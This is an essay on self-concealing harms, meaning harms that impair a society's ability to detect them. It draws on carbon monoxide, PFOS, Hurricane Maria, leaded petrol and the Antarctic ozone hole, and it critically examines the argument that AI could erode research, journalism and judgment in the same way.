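# Harms that impair society's capacity to detect them

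## How a harm can weaken its own detection

Carbon monoxide poisoning is a simple example of a harm that weakens the victim's ability to notice it, and it does so most at the most dangerous doses. The gas forms when fuel burns incompletely, and it has no colour or smell. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Carbon Monoxide Fact Sheet* describes the symptoms. Mild poisoning feels like flu without the fever, and both victims and their doctors can mistake it for flu. Higher levels cause confusion and loss of muscle control, and at sustained levels above 150 to 200 parts per million a person may become disoriented, pass out and die. When the level rises quickly, as it can when someone runs a generator indoors, the victim may become confused without having any milder symptoms first.

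The usual remedy is a carbon monoxide alarm, which the gas does not impair as it does a person's brain. Manufacturers design the alarm to sound before the gas reaches a life-threatening level. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, in its *Know CO* campaign, urges pilots to carry detectors that give an active warning, so that they learn of the gas before it affects their control of the aircraft. Such a device is an *independent instrument*, a way of measuring a harm that the harm itself does not affect. However, an alarm that runs only on mains power depends on the household supply. Generators accounted for 92 US carbon monoxide deaths in 2020, more than any other product, and people often run them during power cuts, which would also silence every mains-only alarm in the house. This is an example of *common-cause failure*, in which a single cause makes several safeguards fail at once. CPSC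 recommends alarms with battery backup.

Some researchers now worry that artificial intelligence could impair a society as the gas impairs a person, by weakening the research, journalism and everyday judgment that would otherwise reveal its effects.

### What makes a harm self-concealing

A *self-concealing harm* is one that, as it grows, lowers the chance that anyone will notice or prove it. It damages *detection capacity*, which is a society's ability to notice a harm, measure it, trace its cause and make the finding known. When this damage gradually reduces people's and institutions' ability to form accurate beliefs and correct mistaken ones, it is usually called *epistemic erosion*.

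A self-concealing harm becomes harder to detect as it grows, which distinguishes it from a harm that is merely slow. Smoking takes decades to cause lung cancer, but it doesn't impair death registers or the work of statisticians, and many people never smoked, so smokers can be compared with them. Among male British doctors aged 35 and over in the early 1950s, lung cancer killed about 7 in every 100,000 non-smokers a year and 166 in every 100,000 of those who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day. More smoking caused more deaths, which made the pattern easier to see.

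Smoking is also an example of a harm that people detected but failed to stop. Those figures appeared in the 1950s, yet smoking caused about 41 million deaths in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada between 1960 and 2020.

Other harms go undetected because people hide them. According to ProPublica, a handful of scientists and lawyers at the manufacturer 3M learned in the 1970s that PFOS, a fluorochemical it made, had entered the blood of people around the United States. Company experiments from about the same time showed that PFOS was toxic, but 3M kept making it until 2000. The secret depended on people staying silent, not on the chemical impairing anyone's thinking, so a person could reveal it, as a former 3M chemist did by going to a reporter. Real cases can mix these types, however, and PFOS also interfered with its own detection.

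### The steps of detection

For a society to detect a harm, a record has to exist, someone has to measure the harm, and a comparison has to show a change. Researchers then have to establish the cause and publish the finding, and people have to believe it. The harm itself can interfere with any of these steps.

Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, damaged the record of its own deaths. The Associated Press reported that it knocked out the entire electrical grid, and the governor later spoke of "zero communication, zero energy, zero highway access". The official death toll stood at 64 until August 2018, when researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths over the six months to February, as GW Today reported in *GW Researchers* (2018). Excess deaths are deaths above the normal number for the period, so counting them requires a tally of the dead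 but not a correct cause on each death certificate. Many certificates didn't mention the storm's role. *Officials raise Puerto Rico's death toll from Hurricane Maria to nearly 3,000 people* (Science News, 2018) attributed this to a lack of clear guidelines for certifying deaths in a disaster. The hurricane is therefore an imperfect example of a harm weakening its own detection, because part of the gap came from a lack of guidelines that the storm exposed but did not cause.

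An instrument can appear to work while giving a misleading reading. A pulse oximeter, the clip put on a hospital patient's finger, estimates how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Carbon monoxide binds to haemoglobin in oxygen's place, and a traditional oximeter cannot tell the two apart, according to the medical review *Carbon Monoxide Poisoning*. A badly poisoned patient may therefore have a normal reading. There were also problems measuring lead and ozone loss, although writers often cite both as harms that sound instruments exposed. Lead contaminated the laboratories that measured it, and the ozone instruments each erred in a different way.

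Even a correct measurement is of little use without a comparison, either to a *baseline*, the level before the suspected harm began, or to an *unexposed comparison group*, people or samples that the suspected cause has not reached. PFOS removed the unexposed group. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *How 3M Execs Convinced a Scientist the PFAS in Human Blood Were Safe* recounts how 3M hired an outside laboratory to test its factory workers' blood. For comparison, the laboratory also tested American Red Cross blood from the general public, which should have been clean, and kept finding a contaminant in it. When the 3M chemist Kris Hansen tested samples from dozens of blood banks in the late 1990s, she found PFOS in every one.

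The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had described the general problem years earlier, in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985). If a whole population has the same exposure to a necessary cause of disease, the standard methods will miss that cause. They compare sick people with healthy ones, or exposed people with unexposed ones, so under uniform exposure they identify only what makes some individuals more susceptible. In Rose's example, researchers in a country where everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. This is worrying for any harm that spreads, because the further it spreads, the fewer unexposed people remain for comparison.

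Establishing a cause often depends on the victim's memory, which carbon monoxide can also impair. *Accidental carbon monoxide poisoning presenting without a history of exposure* (Bennetto, Powter and Scolding, 2008) describes a 42-year-old man who lived alone in a mobile home near Bristol, England. Friends found him semi-conscious on the floor after he had failed to return their calls for 48 hours. In hospital his oximeter reading rose to 99 per cent on oxygen, and nobody tested his blood for carbon monoxide. Doctors gave him three brain scans, two lumbar punctures, a cerebral angiogram and biopsies of muscle and skin, but found no diagnosis that fitted all his symptoms. His speech was impaired, and he could not remember the two days before his friends found him. In the third week his speech and memory improved enough for him to say that he had turned on his gas heating on the first cold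 day of autumn. An engineer then found the boiler in a dangerous state, with ivy blocking the ventilation, and if the man had not remembered turning on the heating, the hospital might have sent him home to the same boiler.

The Bristol man's poisoning was hidden from him and his doctors, but friends elsewhere noticed that he did not ring back and knew within two days that something was wrong. This suggests that the definition should specify which observers a harm is hidden from. A society has fewer outside observers than a person does to notice what its own members miss.

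The available example for the publication step is theoretical and already involves AI. In *Epistemic Destabilization*, Singh argues that generative AI produces claims faster than peer review and expert validation can check them, and calls the surplus "epistemic inflation". If that is right, a sound paper about the problem has to wait for review alongside the unchecked claims. Showing that this has happened would require data on review times and error rates.

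The last step in detecting a harm is believing the evidence for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "epistemic erosion" for the growing difficulty of telling truth from fiction as AI-generated content spreads. Suppose a genuine recording shows a company's product injuring someone. People who know that convincing fakes are easy to make have some reason to doubt the recording, and the company can exploit that doubt. The *liar's dividend* is the advantage a guilty person gains when real evidence can pass for fake. The doubt can be reasonable, because anyone who knows that it takes very little effort to make a persuasive case for a false conclusion should give less weight to persuasive cases in general, including true ones.

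In Puerto Rico and Bristol, people recovered the truth through something that the harm had left intact or that had healed, a tally of deaths in one case and a returning memory in the other. These cases offer little reassurance, because a harm that completely prevented its own detection would not appear in any list of examples.

### The argument about AI

In its plainest form the argument runs:

1. A society detects harms through research, journalism and people's ordinary judgment.
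2. AI may degrade all three.
3. The damage that AI does, including this damage, may therefore go unproved.

Premise 1 needs historical evidence that detection suffered where one of the three was weak or missing, and that other routes, such as lawsuits or an automatic monitor, did not make up for the loss. Examples of harms that scientists or reporters exposed are easy to find, but they are not enough to support the premise.

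Premise 2 contains three claims, and each has to be tested by comparison, such as whether reviewers caught more errors before AI-written papers arrived, or whether people who use AI for a task notice fewer mistakes than similar people who do not. Rose's difficulty applies here too, because once nearly everyone uses AI, or reads what others have written with it, there is no unexposed group left for comparison. Experimenters can create one by assigning some people to use an AI system and others to work without it, but an experiment usually lasts hours or weeks, and the erosion that worries people would take years. The evidence also has to show a net loss, since the same tools can help a reviewer find a fabricated table.

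Statement 3 does not follow from the other two alone. If AI ruined local newspapers but left university laboratories sound, the laboratories could report the damage. The conclusion also needs the assumption that the three safeguards weaken together and no other independent way to detect the harm survives. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) gives one reason to take that assumption seriously. AI agents learn from the same body of information they add to, so other AI systems can absorb an AI-written news report and spread it further. The paper warns that this could contaminate sources that both people and machines treat as ground truth, and push research and reporting towards the same few ways of framing questions and weighing evidence. Reporters and scientists who relied on the same tools could then make the same mistakes, which would be a common-cause failure. The paper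 presents this as a risk and does not claim that it has happened.

Strong evidence for premise 2 counts somewhat against statement 3, because somebody had to detect the damage to report it. If missing evidence were treated as a sign of successful concealment, no observation could count against the argument. A more modest version is defensible, in which some of the damage is measurable now but may become harder to measure. It makes testable predictions, for instance that users will miss errors an experimenter has planted and that their confidence will not fall when they do.

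### Two statements of the idea from 2026

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, come closest to describing AI as a self-concealing harm. They list four features of the AI failures that they think safety work neglects: the failures look plausible, are spread across many components, build up over time, and "degrade correction". They call this last feature a "recursive failure", meaning that the failures weaken the people and institutions that would have caught them. They sort the failures into five layers, from whether a system represents evidence honestly to whether the wider information environment stays fit for future oversight.

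Their account of *calibration debt* explains how the process might work in one office. An AI system gives good answers day after day, so the staff rely on it more and check it less. Serious errors are too rare to correct the habit. Over-reliance can grow without anyone noticing, perhaps until a case has grave consequences. Supervisors may not see the problem in the paperwork either. Kasneci and Kasneci observe that reviewers may approve most of a system's outputs unchanged because the system is good or because the review has become a formality. The approval rate is the same in both cases, much as the oximeter reading is the same for oxygen and carbon monoxide.

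The article supplies mechanisms for premise 2 but does not establish how often they operate. It is a perspective, and states that it contains no new benchmark, formal theory or estimate of how common the failures are. Some of the findings it cites come from simulations or deliberate attacks on systems, and its diagrams of rising risk illustrate hypotheses. It also proposes indicators that organisations could use to track the problem, which it says still need validating.

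*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) considers society as a whole and names three mechanisms of epistemic decline. The first is persuasion and manipulation, which affect what people believe. The second is *cognitive offloading*, handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. The paper argues that AI permits this in a qualitatively different way from earlier technologies, and that this could weaken people's own abilities. The third is feedback loops, between people and AI or between AI systems, that narrow the range of ideas both draw on.

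Yang and colleagues hold that feedback loops already make ideas more uniform. They think the three mechanisms probably amplify one another, and they urge action before institutions lose the capacity to respond, which is close to statement 3. But they also think the evidence suggests that AI could be "an unprecedented lever for improving epistemics", though not by default. A tool that can persuade people of something false can presumably also persuade them to give up a false belief, and a system that saves readers from checking a source could check a thousand sources for a reader who asks. If so, the word "degrade" in premise 2 means that AI leads people to miss more errors than it helps them catch.

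## Lead: a pollutant that contaminated the laboratories measuring it

For about forty years after companies began adding lead to petrol, most measurements of lead in people and their surroundings were unreliable because industrial lead had contaminated the laboratories and raised their readings. The companies that sold the additive also paid for most of the research on it. Both problems delayed detection, but only the contamination is an example of a harm that made itself harder to detect.

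### The deaths of the 1920s and the demand for proof

In the early 1920s General Motors found that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from knocking. The company and its partners sold the treated fuel as "Ethyl Gasoline", without mentioning lead on the label. Workers in the three plants that made the compound soon began to hallucinate and die. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts 13 to 15 known deaths and more than 300 men who became psychotic. Workers called the place where they made the compound the House of Butterflies, because poisoned men tried to brush imaginary insects off their arms.

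At these doses the poisoning was obvious. In this respect lead differs from carbon monoxide, which impairs its victims' judgment most at high doses. Small amounts of lead spread over a whole population did harm that was hard to notice, as Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted in a speech in April 1925. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) recounts his warning that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. A month later he told a federal conference that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognise slight poisoning from inhaled lead, because its symptoms differ from those of swallowed lead.

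Hugh Cumming, the US Surgeon General, had called that conference for 20 May 1925 to consider whether leaded petrol endangered the public. The makers had suspended sales two weeks earlier. Their main scientific spokesman was Robert Kehoe, a young doctor at the University of Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired the year before to investigate its plants. Kehoe promised that the company would stop distributing leaded petrol at once if anyone showed it was an actual hazard, but argued that nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinion. A New York hospital doctor proposed the opposite rule, that the makers should withhold the fuel until someone proved it safe.

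Kehoe's rule prevailed, and Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, explains why it suited the industry whether or not leaded petrol was harmful. The companies would lose nothing if it was harmless, and if it was harmful, they could go on selling it for the many years that proof would take.

The conference asked for a publicly funded inquiry by seven experts, who reported in January 1926 that they saw no good grounds for a ban. They also warned that widespread use might be more dangerous than anything they had been able to study, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic diseases "of a less obvious character". They wanted the research to continue, but the Public Health Service refused to pay for it and accepted Kehoe's advice that the industry should.

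The industry built Kehoe a laboratory, paid all of his salary except one dollar a year from the university, and funded nearly all American research on lead for about fifty years. Kehoe was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which owned the patents on the additive. He told the university's president that his laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead, which was nearly true. (Companies that sell AI systems may now have similar control over evidence of their effects.) The industry controlled the evidence about its own product, much as 3M did with PFOS. But lead also contaminated the measurements of scientists who had no reason to protect it.

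### Why every reading was too high

To find out whether petrol was adding lead to people's bodies, Kehoe needed to know how much lead they would contain without it. He began by comparing men who handled tetraethyl lead at the General Motors plant in Dayton, Ohio, with men there who did not. The second group also took in lead from the plant, but when Kehoe found lead in their blood, he concluded that it was a normal part of the human body.

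When critics pointed this out, he travelled to a village outside Mexico City and tested the soil, food and water, and the villagers' blood, urine and faeces. He found lead there too, and treated this as confirmation. He had also found lead in the villagers' pottery dishes but dismissed it, according to Needleman. Both of the groups he used as unexposed comparisons had been exposed to lead.

Contamination in the laboratory made the problem worse. Kehoe's reagents (the chemicals that prepare a sample for testing), his instruments and the air in the room all carried lead, and some of it got into his samples. Suppose an ancient bone contains 0.1 units of lead and a modern one contains 50, 500 times as much. A laboratory that accidentally adds 10 units to every sample will report 10.1 for the ancient bone and 60 for the modern one. The modern bone now appears to have only about six times as much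 lead as the ancient one, and the ancient bone's measurement is about 100 times its true amount. The error is proportionally largest in the cleanest samples, which are the ones that could have provided a baseline.

In this way a recent pollutant came to look old and natural. Ng (1982), a thesis at the California Institute of Technology, describes thousands of laboratories analysing lead over nearly a century, and researchers mistaking lead they had added themselves for natural lead. Because they overestimated the natural amount, they concluded that industry contributed too little to cause worldwide concern. Industry money can hardly explain an error that common. Repeating the work would not have exposed this common-cause failure, since a second laboratory with the same sort of reagents would also get a high reading, and the agreement would look like confirmation.

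Even an accurate reading might not have raised an alarm, because Kehoe treated lead poisoning as a condition that a person either had or did not have. He set the threshold for young children at 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, and by his definition a child below that level was not poisoned.

### How Clair Patterson found the error

Clair Patterson discovered the contamination while trying to date rocks. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so a crystal's age and uranium content determine how much lead it should contain. At the University of Chicago after the Second World War, Patterson's fellow student George Tilton measured the uranium in zircon crystals from a granite of known age, and Patterson measured the lead. He kept finding too much. In *Clair C. Patterson* (Patterson, 1995), an interview recorded nine months before his death, he recalled tracing the excess to everything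 in the laboratory that came from industry. Testing any one source was difficult because the test itself added lead, so he had to use simultaneous equations to separate the sources, and the work took years. He eventually learned that the lead in one person's hair could contaminate a whole clean laboratory.

Patterson could calculate how much lead his zircons should contain from their uranium and its rate of radioactive decay, and pollution could not change that answer. Kehoe had no such check, because nothing in a blood sample indicates how much lead it should contain. The comparison showed Patterson that his readings were wrong before he knew why.

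To correct them, he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water and reagents, where the staff wore gowns and masks. In 1953 he used lead he had isolated there from a meteorite to measure the age of the Earth at about 4.5 billion years. He then wanted to know how much lead the environment had contained before people began to mine and burn it, which required samples that predated the pollution or came from places it had not reached.

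Patterson started with the ocean. Old sediments on the Pacific floor showed how much dissolved lead had passed through the water over millions of years, and published river measurements implied that about 100 times as much was now flowing in. At first he could not tell whether the flow had risen or the river chemists had contaminated their samples. He collected seawater from different depths and found that the younger water near the surface held far more lead than the older water below. Burning petrol had released more than enough lead to account for the difference.

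In the winter of 1962–63, Clair Patterson and a colleague collected snow at 7,000 feet on Mount Lassen in northern California, Caltech later recounted. The proportions of lead's isotopes, which are atoms of different mass, vary with where the lead came from. Caltech's *Lead*, an October 1965 summary of his work, reports that the proportions in the snow matched those in Los Angeles air and San Diego petrol, but not those in lead that had settled on the sea floor off California in prehistoric times.

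Patterson also went to the Arctic, where each year's snow buries the last and preserves a record of the air. He needed blocks of snow two feet across because the snow held only about a thousandth as much lead as the "pure" water in most laboratories. Chemists who used that water as their baseline could not have measured the lead in the snow.

Patterson published his conclusions in September 1965 in *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*. Scientists at the time called a level of lead "normal" if it was near the average, and tended to assume that normal meant harmless. Patterson instead distinguished the *typical* level, which people have now, from the *natural* level, which they had before human activity contaminated the environment. He estimated that the typical American's body held about 100 times the natural amount of lead. City air contained about 1 microgram per cubic metre,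 2,000 times the natural level of 0.0005. Average blood contained 0.25 parts per million, half the lowest level that doctors then associated with poisoning.

Patterson had estimated the natural values in that article from the abundance of other metals, such as calcium and barium, in people and their surroundings. Later direct measurements suggest that he had been cautious. *Lead in Albacore* (Settle and Patterson, 1980) reported about 500 times as much lead in the skeletons of typical Americans as in the bones of Peruvians who had lived in an unpolluted environment 1,800 years earlier. Canned tuna contained 10,000 times the natural concentration, which chemists had missed for decades through analytical error. Because of the same error, researchers studying lead's effects on cells had unknowingly used contaminated nutrients and controls, so they had never observed what happens at natural levels.

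### The response to Patterson

Kehoe, one of the reviewers of Patterson's article, recommended that the journal publish it so that readers could see Patterson's faults. He called its estimate of natural lead in the body "remarkably naive".

Kehoe and Patterson testified a week apart in June 1966, before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edmund Muskie. Kehoe said that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the Second World War, and that there was no evidence that motorists or traffic policemen were taking in more than before. When Muskie asked whether he was certain, Kehoe replied that he had more experience in the field than anyone alive. Needleman points out that the Cincinnati researchers had taken more of their samples at industrial sites in the early years than later, which may have been enough to produce the decline. Patterson told the senators that a separate body, the National Air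 Sampling Network, had found lead rising in the same city.

Patterson's conclusions cost him funding. He told Needleman that people from Ethyl had visited and tried to buy him out with research support, and that he had answered with a lecture predicting the end of their business. Afterwards, neither the Public Health Service nor the American Petroleum Institute renewed its long-standing contract with him, and some Caltech trustees tried to have him dismissed. In the 1995 interview, he also said that the oil companies had pressed the Atomic Energy Commission to stop funding him. These details come largely from his own recollections about thirty years after the events, and they do not include the funders' reasons. He kept his laboratory running through joint proposals with scientists at other universities who were better at raising money.

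Patterson's exclusion from the next official inquiry is easier to verify. In 1970 the National Research Council began a study of airborne lead for the government. It left out Patterson and two other prominent critics, but its consultants included Kehoe and employees of Ethyl and DuPont. The resulting report said there was no conclusive evidence that ordinary concentrations of lead in the air contributed to lead in the blood, and the industry advertised this as a clean bill of health.

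### What removed lead from petrol

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded in 1970, had two reasons to restrict lead in petrol, one of which did not depend on lead's effects on people. Car makers were adopting catalytic converters to reduce carbon monoxide and smog, and lead disables a converter. The EPA therefore required a supply of essentially lead-free petrol for new cars. In December 1973 it issued a separate rule, on health grounds, to reduce the lead in petrol for older cars. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, recall drafting the health rule as inexperienced new employees whom many colleagues expected to fail. The industry challenged the rule in court, and it took effect only in 1976.

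Opponents of the health rule argued that it was unnecessary because lead emissions would fall anyway as cars with catalytic converters replaced older ones. They were partly right, although emissions would have fallen more slowly. Lead damaged the converters, which engineers could demonstrate without blood tests, and this helped drive its removal from petrol while scientists still disagreed about its effects on children. The end of leaded petrol is therefore weaker evidence that society can detect such harms to health than it first appears.

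For the EPA's main argument, Bridbord and Hanson relied on newer evidence that roadside dust and soil contained a great deal of lead and that children were taking it in, rather than on Patterson's measurements. They thought Patterson was probably right, but they had difficulty relating his findings to a particular amount of lead in petrol. They also feared that the whole rule would fall if the industry discredited him in court.

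Even then the cause was open to dispute, because old paint was also poisoning children, which made the other source of lead easier to overlook. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* (Mielke, Gonzales and colleagues, 2022) quotes a 1969 resolution by the board of the Lead Industries Association to keep attention on old paint as the main source. Many public health scientists also opposed the EPA's rule, some because they feared it would divert resources from the paint problem.

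Lead exposure has since fallen substantially. For *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*, Cerling, Fernandez and Smith (2026) collected present-day hair and preserved childhood hair from people in the Salt Lake City region. Lead averaged 43 parts per million in hair from 1916 to 1959 and about 60 in the 1960s, but only 0.5 in the 2020s. The study had just 47 samples, with fewer than 11 from any period before 2020. Petrol does not account for the whole decline, because two large smelters also operated in the valley until the early 1970s.

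The collection records exposure but contains no unpolluted hair, because lead smelting there began in 1872. Someone with only these samples might take 43 parts per million for the natural level and repeat Kehoe's mistake. For lead and other harms, an archive gives a true baseline only if it begins before the harm does.

### The harm to children

Patterson had shown that people carried far more lead than was natural, but not that it was hurting them. Needleman and his colleagues provided some of the evidence of harm in 1979. They measured lead in the dentine of children's milk teeth, where it accumulates. According to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*, none of the children had clinical signs of lead poisoning, yet those with more lead in their teeth did worse on IQ tests and on measures of verbal and auditory processing, and behaved worse at school.

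A correlation of this kind could have other explanations, such as poverty, which might expose children to both more lead and worse schools. Later studies strengthened the case. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, researchers in several countries found that IQ fell as blood lead rose, with no sign of a threshold. In a study of more than 4,000 children, maths and reading scores fell as blood lead rose, even among those below 5 micrograms per decilitre, a small fraction of the level at which Kehoe thought poisoning began.

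Such studies were not possible until the pollution declined. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that 99.8 per cent of American children in a survey of 1976 to 1980 had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The estimated pre-industrial level was 0.016. Researchers could compare children who had a lot of lead with children who had somewhat less, as Needleman did, but almost nobody had very little. This is the problem that Rose described, and it hid the effect of the first few micrograms, which do the most damage per unit. Bridbord and Hanson say that scientists could not have identified the effects of low levels until the phase-out of leaded petrol had begun.

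McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated the total IQ loss from lead. They took children's blood lead levels from national surveys that began in 1976. They had no representative measurements for 1940 to 1975, so they predicted blood lead in those years from the amount of leaded petrol Americans had used. They then converted the levels into lost IQ points using the results of an international analysis. By this method, Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 each. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost the most, at 5.9 points each on average.

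The blood levels reflect lead from paint and pipes as well as from petrol, the main source. The estimate for the worst-affected group is the least direct, because it depends both on predicted blood levels and on the IQ these people would have had without lead, which nobody could observe.

### Whether lead dulled the people who had to notice it

These losses raise the possibility that lead also conceals its harm more directly, by making a population less able to recognise it. An average loss of a few IQ points can greatly reduce the share of people with very high scores. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 per cent of people score above 130. If lead lowered everyone's score by 5.9 points, only about 0.8 per cent would score that high. The loss could be serious if detecting a subtle harm depends on the number of such people.

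The dates make this an unlikely explanation for the delay in the United States. Kehoe was born in 1893 and Patterson in 1922, both before leaded petrol went on sale. The people most affected were infants or not yet born when the two men testified, and the oldest of them were about 20 when the EPA imposed its rapid phase-down of lead in 1986. Paint, pipes and smelters may have affected earlier generations, but McFarland and colleagues made no estimate for anyone born before 1940.

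Lead is known to have contaminated laboratory measurements, but the idea that it also dulled people's judgment of danger is still a hypothesis. It is more plausible for countries that kept leaded petrol longer, because people who grew up with it would have been adults while it was still on sale. Leaded petrol was not eliminated worldwide until 2021. Testing the hypothesis would require checking whether places with more childhood exposure took longer to notice hazards, after allowing for differences in wealth and in the strength of the lead industry. It would also help to know whether adults who were exposed to more lead as children judge evidence of danger less well than siblings who were exposed to less. The IQ studies do not address either question.

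### The causes of the forty-year delay

Forty years passed between Henderson's warning and Patterson's article, and contaminated laboratories explain only part of the delay. Mielke notes that before the 1940s no instrument could measure small enough quantities of lead, so Kehoe could not have found the natural level in 1926 even with clean reagents. Industry funding kept the number of critics small throughout the period, and before 1970 no federal agency had clear authority to protect the public from environmental hazards.

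Once sensitive instruments existed, however, contamination became the main technical obstacle, and it worsened as lead pollution increased. By the early 1970s, American cars were releasing more than 270,000 tons of lead a year, which made clean air, clean reagents and unexposed people harder to find. Lead pollution therefore fits the definition of a self-concealing harm, but the concealment was incomplete because lead could not alter the decay of uranium or reach samples that were already buried. A geochemist from outside the field, who had set out to measure the age of the Earth, made use of these limits.

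## Ozone loss: several instruments, each wrong in a different way

In October 1983, a British research station, a NASA satellite and an American station at the South Pole all measured the ozone above Antarctica, about a third of which was missing. The British readings were correct, but hardly anyone outside the team had seen them. The satellite readings were roughly correct too, but the scientists in charge of them suspected a fault and checked them against the South Pole readings, which were wrong. Unlike lead, which had biased many laboratories' measurements in the same direction, ozone loss damaged none of these instruments, and scientists resolved the confusion in less than two years.

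### The loss that scientists expected

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. The ozone layer lies in the stratosphere, mostly between about 15 and 35 kilometres up, and absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer and damage plants. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in *Dobson units*. One hundred units is enough ozone to form a layer one millimetre thick at 0°C and sea-level pressure. Halley, a British station on the Antarctic coast, used to have about 300 units overhead in early spring.

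Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) widely in refrigerators and spray cans. Air currents carry CFCs up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, from the British government's research funder, UKRI, explains why Antarctica is especially vulnerable. A ring of wind called the *polar vortex* holds cold air in place there. In winter the ozone layer cools to below −78°C, and clouds form. Reactions on the clouds convert the chlorine to an active form, which destroys ozone when the sun returns in spring.

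Scientists did not yet understand the role of these clouds in the early 1980s. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recall that models predicted a global ozone loss of only about 1 per cent a decade. Scientists expected the first signs about 40 kilometres up, where ozone varies little naturally but is also scarce. Total ozone varies a good deal naturally, and instruments drift, so nobody expected to see a change in the total for at least ten years.

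The forecasts came from simple models that treated the atmosphere as a single column of air at 30 degrees north. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985), the article that announced the discovery, objected that people often accepted such results by default as global estimates.

### Why NASA doubted its satellite

NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite went into orbit in October 1978. One of its instruments mapped total ozone across the globe, and another also measured how ozone varied with height. Within a year contaminants had settled on the optics of both. An international panel concluded that neither could reliably detect changes as small as the models predicted. In about 1983 NASA found a way to improve the record, but its computers were slow and it had no digital link to transfer the data, so processing ran about nine months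 behind. According to Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked at NASA, the agency did not process the data for October 1983 until June 1984.

The satellite measured sunlight that the atmosphere scattered back into space. To turn this into a stable estimate of ozone, the software had to start from a plausible profile, meaning an amount of ozone at each height. NASA gave it 21 standard profiles based on earlier measurements, with totals between 200 and 650 units. Results far outside that range were unreliable, so the software flagged them.

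The cut-off was 180 units, according to a letter from Richard McPeters printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990). It was a sensible precaution, because the mapping instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, some of which were bound to be faulty, and nobody had ever reliably measured so little ozone. At the predicted global rate of loss, a column of 300 units would have taken at least four centuries to fall below 180.

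In mid-1984 the NASA team noticed a sudden jump in the number of readings flagged as too low. The satellite was well past its one-year design life, so they first suspected a fault, but they soon ruled that out. Climate scientist Gavin Schmidt adds in *What did NASA know?* (2017) that readings from the rest of the world looked normal. Those regions were in effect a comparison group, which gave the team a reason to keep investigating.

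The NASA team next looked for measurements from the ground. The South Pole station had a Dobson spectrophotometer, which measures the ozone overhead from the strength of sunlight at particular ultraviolet wavelengths, and NASA had long trusted the station as a check on its satellites. For October 1983 the station reported about 300 units, while the satellite showed less than 180. The station's staff had taken their readings at the wrong wavelengths, but the NASA team did not know this. The mistake was hard to spot because it happened to produce the value everyone expected, and an implausible reading, such as 600, would probably have done less damage.

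### The readings from Halley

Scientists at Halley had measured ozone with the same type of instrument since 1956. The British Antarctic Survey, which ran the station, did not send the readings to the global data archive in Canada, so the NASA team could not find them there. Much of the record had not been entered into a computer. When the physicist Jonathan Shanklin joined the Survey in 1977, he had to work through a large backlog of readings on paper.

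Shanklin has said that he compared recent values with old ones for a public open day, expecting to reassure people who feared that the supersonic airliner Concorde or spray cans might be damaging the ozone layer. Instead, he found that spring ozone had fallen. As he worked through the backlog, he found that it had been declining since the late 1970s, and by 1984 it was about two-thirds of its level in earlier decades. A second British station, about a thousand miles away, had also recorded a decrease.

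In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's centre at Wallops Island, Virginia. He reported values of around 200 units at Halley and asked whether satellite data could confirm them. Wallops collected ozone data from balloons and rockets, but a different centre ran the satellite instruments. A manager replied that he had forwarded the letter to a colleague who worked on ozone. Bhartia and McPeters say there is no record that the colleague contacted the satellite team.

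In a later comment on Schmidt's article, Shanklin said he had also asked the NASA office that arranged comparisons with the satellite, and that "fortunately there was no reply". He did not explain why this was fortunate, but a reply might have led NASA to publish first.

Better communication would not have settled the matter in 1983, because NASA was still months away from processing that October's data. Its satellites had also occasionally measured about 200 units over Antarctica since 1970, so a low reading was not remarkable in itself. The long decline was remarkable, and Shanklin could establish it only because Halley's record began two decades before the decline started.

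Japanese scientists also had a chance to raise the alarm. Shigeru Chubachi measured unusually low ozone at Japan's Syowa station in 1982 and presented the results at a conference in Greece in 1984. According to Martin Heimann, another commenter on Schmidt's article, people there told him to check his instrument's calibration.

None of the scientists who discounted low readings expected a large loss. This shared expectation is the nearest thing to a common-cause failure in the story, and it came from the models, not from the ozone loss itself. Their caution was reasonable and had a precedent at Halley. In an account quoted by the British Antarctic Survey, G. M. B. Dobson, who designed the spectrophotometer, described the station's first readings, taken in 1956. The September and October values were about 150 units lower than he expected from Arctic measurements, and he suspected a large mistake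 or a faulty instrument until the same pattern returned a year later.

The low values of 1956 were real but natural, because the vortex over Antarctica lasts well into spring and keeps ozone low until it breaks up. The 300 units that surprised Dobson became the baseline, and by October 1996 Halley was recording 149. Some people have since wrongly cited his account as evidence that the ozone hole existed in 1956, and that CFCs therefore cannot have caused it.

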